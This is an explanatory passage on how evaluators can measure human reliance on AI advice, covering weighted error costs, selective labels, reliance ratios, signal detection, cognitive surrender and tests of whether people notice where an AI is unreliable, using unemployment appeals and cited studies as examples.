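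That may be the right decision for some tasks, but it makes accuracy useless as a measure of involvement. If a tool gets 95 of 100 appeals right, a clerk who signs every draft unread scores 95%. A referee who reads every draft, corrects three of the five wrong ones and mistakenly overrides three right ones also scores 95%. A second referee, who corrects three and mistakenly overrides five, scores 93%. Neither referee scores higher than the clerk, although both exercised judgement and the clerk did not.

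Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the final accuracy helps only a little, because the result is zero for both the clerk and the first referee. The evaluator should therefore report how many overrides were correct and how many were mistaken, alongside the final score.

### When some errors are worse than others

Accuracy also treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping people who prevent rare but very costly errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. An evaluator can allow for this by giving each kind of error a weight, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, do for bail decisions. For unemployment appeals, the total loss would be

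loss = wrongful grants + w × wrongful denials

where w is how many times worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful grant. Suppose that in 1,000 appeals the two arrangements make these errors:

| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | Accuracy | Loss if w = 1 | Loss if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 10 | 95% | 50 | 130 |
| Referee with AI | 15 | 45 | 94% | 60 | 90 |

The AI is more accurate, but the referee does less harm if a wrongful denial is three times as bad as a wrongful grant. The two do equal harm if a wrongful denial is 1.4 times as bad. Reporting this break-even point lets readers who disagree about how to weight the two errors see whether their disagreement affects the conclusion. If the agency wants a single score, it should choose the weight before it sees the results.

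Schoeffer and colleagues suggest the F-score as another measure. It can penalise accepting wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice, but this weighting may not match the harm to claimants, since wrong advice can be to grant a claim or to deny one. The standard version also inflates the scores of passive reviewers. A clerk who accepts all the advice from a tool that is right 70% of the time gets an F-score of 82%.

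### Outcomes nobody sees

In many kinds of work, the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well a candidate performs only after hiring them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) uses these examples to explain *selective labels*, which are outcomes that are missing for one of the possible decisions. An evaluator who scores only the loans a bank made will miss the creditworthy applicants it refused.

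Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment can partly solve this. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without AI advice and 1,000 with it, and a lottery determines which cases come with advice. These are the results for the defendants released without bail:

| | Released, no new offence | Released, new offence |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 600 | 150 |
| With advice | 610 | 130 |

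Nobody knows how many of the remaining defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released. But because of the lottery, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released ten more such people with advice than without it, then ten fewer must have faced bail unnecessarily. The judge also released 20 fewer people who went on to offend, so the advice prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown. This calculation assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

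Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk-scoring tool recommended for or against cash bail. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. The judge's error rate did not change significantly, so an evaluator who tracked only agreement would have seen the tool's influence but missed that it brought no measurable improvement. The trial had no arm in which the tool decided alone, so the method gives only a range of possible differences between the tool alone and the judge. Even so, the tool alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

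When a lottery is impossible, researchers can sometimes use differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies of courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have held, so researchers can observe how such defendants behave after release, but they have no such data on defendants whom every judge would hold.

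Decisions can also change the outcome that evaluators later use to score them, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses. If a doctor treats a patient because an AI warned of a decline, and the patient recovers, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Evaluators can also treat agreement as ground truth, as in Nevada's contract. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cites data from 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but they could see the list when they chose.

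### Late outcomes and luck

Some outcomes take years, and the agency may have replaced the AI by then. Scoring only the cases that have finished can mislead, because good and bad outcomes may take different amounts of time. A borrower can default in the first year of a ten-year loan, but usually finishes repaying it only at the end of the term, so the first loans to finish will include too many defaults. The evaluator should follow every case for the same period and report how many are still open at the end of it.

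Luck complicates the scoring even when every outcome is known. A judge who releases 100 defendants, each with a 5% chance of reoffending, should expect about five to reoffend. Those five releases look like errors afterwards, but they may have been no worse than the other 95 given the information available at the time. Averaging over many comparable cases reduces this problem, which is especially serious when reviewing a single bad outcome.

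Small studies can also produce complementarity by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a person who accepts seven of ten recommendations at random from an AI that is right on seven. That person has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. More cases do not always make such luck much less likely. With 100 recommendations, 60 of them right, someone who accepts 95 at random has about a 31.4% chance of beating the AI, which happens if at least three of the five overrides reject wrong advice. Before crediting a reviewer with improving on the AI, the evaluator should calculate how often random overrides would have done as well.

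### How accurate advice can make decisions worse

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that even perfectly accurate advice can harm a decision, by discouraging people from looking for evidence themselves. The paper's model comes from *rational inattention*, a branch of economics that assumes people search for information only as long as the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort.

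In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has one of three conditions. Not treating is worth 0 in every case.

| Condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | +3 |

Without the AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding. Her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient, and subtracting 0.244 for the investigation leaves 0.120.

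Now an AI tells her, with perfect accuracy, whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it isn't, the probability that treatment would be harmful rises from 60% to two-thirds, and further investigation no longer seems worth the effort. She therefore treats none of these patients, including those with the mild condition, who would have benefited. Her decisions are now worth 10% of 3, or 0.300 per patient, 17.6% less than before. The doctor herself is better off, because her payoff after subtracting the effort of investigating rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

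The advice answered one question and led her to stop asking another. An audit that looked only for accepted errors would miss this, because she did not follow any wrong advice. Chen and colleagues also show that making advice more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. Partial information may be enough to make people stop searching but not enough to replace what they would have found, whereas complete information makes the search unnecessary.

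This harm cannot occur in their model if there are only two possible states of the world. It can still occur when there are only two possible decisions, as in the choice between treating and not treating. An unemployment appeal also ends in a grant or a denial, but the decision may depend on why the worker was absent, what the employer knew and which rule applies. The result proves that such harm is possible but does not show how common it is in practice.

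Chen and colleagues recommend that audits track follow-up tests, record reviews and other checks as well as final decisions. In Nevada, an evaluator could log which documents referees open and whether they look up the cited law, then compare referees who receive drafts with referees who don't. If referees with drafts check less and their rulings are just as good, the tool has saved them time. If their rulings are worse even where the drafts contain no errors, the reduced checking is a likely cause.

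## Measuring whether reliance follows the quality of the advice

Suppose a referee decides 200 unemployment appeals under a sequential protocol, recording an initial judgement on each appeal before she reads the AI's draft. The evaluator establishes the right answer to every appeal and sorts the cases by whether her initial judgement and the draft were right.

| Initial judgement and AI draft | Cases | Right final decisions |
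|---|---|---|
| Both right | 100 | 100 |
| Referee wrong, AI right | 60 | 45 |
| Referee right, AI wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |

The referee got 120 appeals right by herself (60%) and 153 with the drafts (76.5%). The AI got 160 right (80%). Her final decision matched the draft in 177 cases, so her acceptance rate was 88.5%. Researchers use several measures of how well a referee tells good drafts from bad ones, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same referee.

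### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with a pair of ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

The referee's relative AI reliance is 45/60, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both. She accepted three-quarters of the AI's corrections but gave up a right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where its draft was wrong.

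Both ratios exclude the 120 cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start. If both were right, nobody can tell whether she relied on the draft or on her own judgment. If both were wrong and she still reached the right answer, she relied on neither. Only 57 of her 177 acceptances involved a change of mind.

Leaving out these cases makes the ratios less precise. Her relative self-reliance depends on only 20 appeals, so its 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. Experts provide even less data, because a referee who is right on 95% of 200 appeals can contribute at most ten cases to relative AI reliance. Those cases are also the ones she found hardest, so her score can't be compared directly with that of a colleague who struggled with different appeals. The evaluator should separately report the cases where the referee and the AI were both wrong, because neither ratio counts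 the wrong rulings those 20 claimants received.

High self-reliance can also be mistaken for good judgement. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong half the time. When the advice came without explanations, people kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance) and gave up a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance). The researchers took the first figure as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But people also gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time, close to the 30% for right advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the quality of the advice.

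Adding the two ratios and subtracting 1 gives a simple check for this. The result is 0 if a person switches equally often to right and wrong advice, and 1 if they always choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's. It is 0.15 for the referee and about 0.01 for the people judging hotel reviews. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 69%, so the result rose to 0.08. Accuracy rose by 2.45 points after advice with highlighting and fell by 1.56 points after advice without it. The highlighting may have helped people a little, although the rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant.

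### How the definition changes the result

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed differ in which cases they count. Ten of the 22 use what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision and ignores the initial judgement. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. The remaining two use the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which classifies all eight combinations of initial judgement, advice and final decision by whether the person ended up right or wrong.

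On the traditional view, the referee accepted 32 of the 40 wrong drafts, an over-reliance rate of 80%. If the evaluator counts only the wrong drafts she initially disagreed with, the rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her under-reliance rate is 9% on the traditional view, because she rejected 15 of the 160 correct drafts, and 25% if the evaluator counts only the 60 correct drafts she initially disagreed with.

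The traditional rate measures what share of the AI's errors reach claimants, and the other measures how often the AI's advice led the referee to abandon a right answer. A reader who compares one study's traditional rate with another study's rate of the other kind will draw the wrong conclusion. Thirteen of the studies report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance, so some could miss that an intervention prevents one kind of error by causing the other. Nearly all of the studies tested novices, so there is little evidence on which measures work best for professionals.

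### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as how much overpaid benefit a claimant must return, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a referee first estimates $2,000, the AI suggests $3,000 and she settles on $2,600, the weight is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that drops the signs of the differences. That version would also give 0.6 if she reacted to the advice by lowering her estimate to $1,400, so it is better to keep the signs.

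The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. If the referee starts at $2,990, sees advice of $3,000 and ends at $2,900, the weight is −9. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how far the advice must be from the initial estimate for a case to count.

Calculating the weight does not require ground truth, so it can measure influence even where no answer is right. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the influence was good. If the referee's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of

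best weight = referee's error variance / (referee's error variance + AI's error variance)

If a referee's typical error is $600 and the AI's is $300, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 360,000/450,000, or 0.8. If she gives it an average weight of 0.6, she is relying on the AI too little.

Different ways of using the advice can still produce the same average. She might move 60% of the way toward the AI's estimate every time, or adopt 60% of its estimates completely and ignore the rest. The second pattern would be better if she ignored the bad estimates, and worse if she ignored the good ones. Comparing her average weight on accurate and inaccurate advice shows which kind she tended to ignore.

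### Signal detection

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to measure separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. Applied to AI advice, the theory assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some correct ones. The reviewer accepts any recommendation whose apparent soundness passes a threshold.

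Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. The evaluator converts each percentage into a z-score, which is its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle:

sensitivity = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

bias = −[z(0.90) + z(0.60)] / 2 = −0.77

Sensitivity is the distance between a reviewer's average impression of right advice and their average impression of wrong advice. It is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two apart. A negative bias means the reviewer leans towards accepting advice, and this reviewer leans strongly.

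Another reviewer accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. Her sensitivity is almost the same, at 1.05, but her bias is 0. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the AI is right 80% of the time. The first reviewer then makes the right decision in 80% of cases, and the second in 70%. The first reviewer would do slightly better if she accepted even more of the AI's advice. With the same sensitivity, she could accept about 97% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, and she would then make the right decision in almost 82% of cases.

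A strong lean towards accepting is not always a fault, because the best threshold depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong draft does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and the AI is right 80% of the time, the best bias is 0.

Sensitivity can't be calculated when a reviewer accepts all or none of one kind of advice, because the z-score is then infinite. Evaluators usually add half a case to each count to avoid this. More seriously, someone who never uses the advice can still have high sensitivity. A referee who never opens the drafts and decides 90% of appeals correctly will match about 90% of the right drafts and 10% of the wrong ones, if her errors are unrelated to the AI's. That gives a sensitivity of 2.56, which reflects only her knowledge of unemployment law.

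An evaluator who has people's initial judgements can restrict the calculation to cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The referee with 200 appeals switched to 75% of the right drafts she initially disagreed with and 60% of the wrong ones. Her sensitivity on those cases is 0.42, so she had some ability to tell right drafts from wrong ones, but not much.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

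In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues ask how much a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much by following it in the wrong cases. Their method compares four scores, which for the referee are:

| Score | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always following the AI or always herself, whichever is better | 160 |
| Benchmark: the best choice in every disagreement | 180 |
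| Best possible with her number of switches | 177 |
| Her actual score | 153 |

The benchmark is 180 because even perfect choices between her answer and the AI's cannot fix the 20 cases where both were wrong. To reach it, she would have had to follow the AI in 60 of the 80 disagreements. She followed it in 57. Had she picked those 57 perfectly, she would have missed only three right drafts and scored 177. The two losses are

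reliance loss = (180 − 177) / (180 − 160) = 0.15

discrimination loss = (177 − 153) / (180 − 160) = 1.20

A loss of 1 equals everything that she and the AI could gain by combining their judgements. Her losses add up to 1.35 because she did worse than the AI alone. If she already chose perfectly which drafts to follow, a manager could recover at most three cases by persuading her to follow the AI slightly more often. Recovering the other 24 depends on her learning which drafts to follow.

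Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered four-choice law school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues made the AI about as accurate as the participants and compared no explanation with three kinds of explanation. People with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all four conditions. The explanations raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

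The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people which kinds of question the AI gets wrong would therefore probably have helped more than warning them to trust it less.

Another reanalysis used data from an experiment on predicting re-arrests. People who recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Asking for an initial judgement may bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

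The method can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgements would barely have improved on always following its advice.

### Allowing for chance and confidence

Campagner and colleagues object that Schemmer and colleagues' ratios discard much of the data. Their alternative measure of over-reliance, which they call automation bias, divides the odds that wrong advice misleads a person by the odds that the person resists it, with both odds calculated over all cases. For the referee, the ratio is (12/188) / (8/192), or 1.53. A value above 1 means that wrong advice misled her more often than she resisted it. But including all 200 cases adds almost no information, because the result still depends on the 20 cases where she was right and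 the AI was wrong. With 2,000 appeals and the same 20 cases, the ratio would be 1.50.

Their other measures make more use of the cases where the person and the AI agreed. Agreement can still affect a person's confidence, so they count it as appropriate reliance if confidence rises when both are right or falls when both are wrong. They then correct for chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

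A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative score is worse than chance. A separate "influence index" measures how much closer people's decisions move to the AI's after they see its advice, whether or not the advice is right.

Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw AI advice and decided again.

| Task | Agreement with AI | Switched to match AI | Influence index | Appropriate influence |
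|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | −0.59 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The radiologists who read knee scans and the orthopaedists who read X-rays agreed with the AI almost equally often. But the radiologists hardly ever changed their minds because of it, even when they were wrong and the AI was right, while the orthopaedists switched to its answer in about one case in five.

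The appropriate influence scores are harder to interpret. The orthopaedists' odds of being right doubled with the AI's help, yet they scored below chance. One possible reason is that the measure counts a case against a doctor who is right and already completely certain, because she cannot become more confident when the AI agrees. The X-ray study also had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. An evaluator who uses this measure should report switches and changes in confidence separately, so that readers can see what produced the score.

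### When two equally accurate tools produce different reliance

Reliance also depends on which errors the AI makes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI tools. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. They selected 30 right and 30 wrong recommendations from each tool, so the advice participants saw was equally accurate from both.

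| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Sum minus 1 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

If we look only at self-reliance, people seem to have used better judgement with the dengue-heavy tool. But they corrected only 12% of their wrong answers when its advice was right, and gave up 25% of their right answers when its advice was wrong. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the tool's bias and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. This can explain the low AI reliance, but not why wrong advice persuaded them more easily than right advice.

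In the experiment, the tool also influenced participants' initial judgements, which were supposed to show what they would decide without it. As participants worked with the dengue-heavy tool, they diagnosed dengue more often even before they saw its advice on a new patient. Both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios miss this influence, because a person who has absorbed the AI's errors will agree with it from the start. An evaluator can look for it by comparing the initial judgements of regular users with those of people who have never used the tool.

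### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They distinguish this from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person deliberately hands over a limited task, as when using a calculator.

Three experiments tested the idea with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles tend to prompt an intuitive but wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Instructions hidden from participants made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

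People who had the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and when it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. If they had copied its answer on some trials and ignored it on the rest, the 40-point difference between these two effects would mean they copied it on about 40% of trials. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

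The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for right answers and feedback after each question. These changes affected how well people did overall, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. The effect was stronger among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The results are good evidence that people's accuracy can depend on the AI's. They are weaker evidence of surrender, because someone may adopt a wrong answer after thinking about it and finding it convincing. To distinguish surrender from persuasion, an evaluator could record people's initial answers, measure how long they spend on the AI's reasoning, or check whether they notice an obvious contradiction in it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' broader claim that AI now influences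 decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments with short puzzles cannot establish this for decisions such as medical diagnoses or benefit appeals.

### Can it be reasonable to accept wrong advice?

A referee may accept a wrong draft for good reasons. If the AI has been right in 95 of 100 similar disagreements, following it in the next one is sensible, even if it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's distinction between *outcome-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, and *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether following the advice was likely to give the better result. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios measure outcome-graded reliance.

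Evaluators can test how far this defence goes by grouping similar cases. Suppose the referee's 80 disagreements with the AI divide as follows:

| Appeal file | Disagreements | AI right | Referee right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| Long | 25 | 8 | 17 |

If file length is the only useful clue, her best strategy is to follow the AI on short files and her own judgment on long ones. She would then get 69 of the 80 disagreements right, for a total of 169 out of 200. This is a fairer standard than the benchmark of 180, which requires her to know the right answer in advance.

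She accepted 12 wrong drafts against her own initial judgement. At most three of these were on short files, where following the AI was reasonable, so at least nine were on long files, where she had been more accurate than the AI. She also rejected 15 correct drafts, but up to eight of these may have been on long files, where she had good reason to trust her own judgement.

This defence also depends on what people know about the AI. The AI in the hotel review experiment was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Someone who knew only the 86% figure would have had good reason to follow nearly all the advice, and would have scored close to 0 on self-reliance. Von Felten and colleagues told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, then gave them cases from the dengue-heavy tool,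 among which dengue was common. Rejecting a dengue diagnosis was sensible given what participants had been told, but it counted as under-reliance whenever the diagnosis was right. Before blaming participants for poor calibration, an evaluator should check that they had a fair chance to learn how reliable the AI was on the test cases.

A good track record is a weaker excuse for accepting a wrong draft when the error was easy to find. If one draft in 20 is wrong and a one-minute check of the cited law exposes half of these errors, referees spend 40 minutes checking, on average, for each error they find. That is little time compared with the harm of wrongly denying someone months of benefits. A referee who skips the check may be right that the draft is probably correct and still be neglecting her job.

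Suppose the AI is more accurate than a referee on every kind of case she can distinguish, and checking its drafts is never worth the time. Signing every draft would then be well-calibrated reliance, but her own judgement would no longer affect any of the rulings.

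## Testing whether people recognise where the AI stops being reliable

A referee can score well on reliance calibration without knowing which appeals the AI handles badly. If the AI fails on appeals from seasonal workers and the sample includes only one such appeal, her score can't show how she will handle the many that arrive when the ski season ends. She may also have caught the errors in the sample by checking every draft against the file, which she can't do when she is short of time and has to choose which drafts to check.

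Evaluators have four ways to test whether people recognise where the AI stops being reliable. They can ask people to predict the AI's errors, mix in cases outside its scope, worsen its performance without telling them, or let them refer a case to someone else.

### What makes a boundary learnable

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define an AI's *error boundary* as the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. They used a game to study how people learn this boundary. In the game, an AI labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or sound. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have a computer find the true answer, for no gain or loss, so accepting was worthwhile only if the AI had more than an 80% chance of being right. Players could not judge the objects themselves,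 so they could do well only by learning when the AI failed.

In one version, the AI failed on every small circle and nothing else. One player first learned to override it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. Players scored lower when the errors followed two rules instead of one, and generally also when the objects had more features. Randomness made learning harder too. When the AI was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the rest, only about half the players chose the better action, and they barely improved with practice. These results probably overstate how well the average person would do, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players.

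People cannot learn even a simple pattern of failures if they cannot see what the failing cases have in common. For example, a tool may fail on scanned letters that have a corrupted text layer but look normal on the referee's screen.

Real boundaries can also be counterintuitive. A 2023 experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the phrase "jagged frontier", meaning that an AI may fail at one task and succeed at another that seems just as hard. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better than those who didn't on tasks within its abilities, but were more often wrong on a task chosen to be beyond them.

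People using an AI less often is weak evidence that they have learned where it stops being reliable. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of either easier or harder diagram tasks. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes, but the experiment did not show whether they could learn where it made them.

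### Forecasting the AI's errors

The most direct test is to show people new cases and ask how likely the AI is to get each one right. The evaluator then compares each forecast with the outcome, counting 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0. To see whether a score shows any knowledge of the boundary, the evaluator compares it with the score for forecasting the AI's overall accuracy, or base rate, every time:

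skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the base rate)

Suppose an AI gets 76 of 80 appeals with short files right, but only 4 of 20 with long files. The evaluator tells the referees that its overall accuracy is 80%. For each appeal, one referee forecasts an 80% chance that the AI is right. Another knows that the AI is unreliable on long files. A third believes that it is unreliable when the claimant has a lawyer, but it gets 16 of those 20 appeals right, which is also 80%.

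| Referee's belief | Forecasts | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 80% for every appeal | 0.16 | 0 |
| Fails on long files | 95% for short files, 20% for long | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Fails when there is a lawyer | 95% without a lawyer, 20% with one | 0.25 | −0.56 |

All three referees expect the AI to be right 80% of the time on average, so asking how much they trust it in general would not distinguish them. The referee with the mistaken theory does worse than the one with no theory.

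Referees should make these forecasts before they see the AI's draft. Otherwise, a referee who spots a mistake in the draft will appear to have known in advance that the AI would fail. The evaluator should also ask each referee how likely she is to get the case right herself. If her two sets of forecasts are nearly identical, she may be assuming that the AI struggles with whatever she finds hard.

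*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) used a version of this test to study how people generalise from what they see. Participants forecast whether an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their forecast. Participants did not revise their forecasts for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds and collected 18,972 responses.

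Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic and gets every answer right. If she assumes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, a third of the answers will be wrong. They also estimated that, where mistakes have serious consequences, people would be overconfident about the largest models of the time. That estimate came from a statistical model of people's beliefs, so it does not show what people would have delegated.

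Predicting the AI's errors accurately also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The referee who knows that the AI is less reliable on long files may still sign those drafts unread when she is busy, so the evaluator should check whether she spends longer on the drafts she expects to be wrong.

### Mixing in cases outside the AI's scope

Some cases differ from anything the developers built or tested the AI to handle. The evaluator can mix such cases into ordinary work and ask people to flag any for which they would not use the AI. Suppose a tool's developers tested it only on appeals from employees. The evaluator adds 20 appeals from self-employed workers to 180 ordinary ones, and a referee flags 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 180:

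hit rate = 14/20 = 70%

false-alarm rate = 18/180 = 10%

Both rates are necessary, because a referee who flagged everything would have a hit rate of 100%. If only 1% of real appeals are out of scope, even a false-alarm rate of 10% means that about 93% of her flags will be false alarms, and colleagues may start to ignore them. Making out-of-scope cases more common in the test than in practice may also make people unusually watchful, as planted errors can.

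The evaluator should score each flag by whether the case was out of scope, even if the AI got it right. A draft about a self-employed worker may reach the right result by luck, but a referee who distrusted it still recognised that the case was out of scope. It also helps to include odd-looking cases that the tool handles well, such as appeals with handwritten letters. A referee who flags those too is noticing what is unusual to her, which may have little to do with where the AI fails.

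If an evaluator studies only the cases where the AI is wrong, people who are generally suspicious of it can appear to recognise where it is unreliable. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 244 people each made 24 judgements about art with AI advice, which was wrong for five of the judgements. People who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42).

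### Making the AI worse without notice

A person who knows where the AI stops being reliable may not notice when that point changes. To test this, the evaluator lowers the AI's accuracy partway through a series of cases and counts how many more cases the person sees before reporting a change. People need a way to report it at any time, such as a button on the screen, because an evaluator who asks only at the end cannot tell when they noticed.

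User complaints are a poor substitute for testing whether people recognise where the AI stops being reliable. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that in 79% of the AI's failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of those users may have noticed the failure without showing it.

A control group should work with an AI whose accuracy stays the same. If 30% of that group also report a decline, a detection rate of 40% in the main group is much less impressive. The evaluator should also report how many people never noticed the decline. If six of ten referees notice it after an average of 30 cases and four never do, that average covers only the six who noticed.

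The delay matters because of the harm done in the meantime, which Liu measures as a share of earlier performance:

loss = average of (1 − performance after the change / performance before it)

Liu measured how much of their earlier performance people lost after an AI became less reliable, counting any period at or above the earlier level as zero loss. The data came from a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of 30 trials. Participants' final moves were good 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. They therefore lost 70% of their earlier performance at first and 53% later, an average of about 62%. The moves they chose before seeing advice showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice was probably responsible. Only four of the 48 participants whose earlier performance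 was high enough to compare got back to 90% of it by the last five trials.

Loss does not show whether people noticed the change, because a weak player may realise the advice has become useless and still be unable to find a good move.

### Forty-eight clinicians and a failing heart-sound AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested in a randomised study whether clinicians would notice an AI failing. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using visual displays of the sound and AI advice that the researchers had edited to contain a set number of errors.

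The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the sound and the display also came from different recordings, as an extra sign of malfunction. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before classifying each recording, while the other half classified it themselves first and could then revise their answer.

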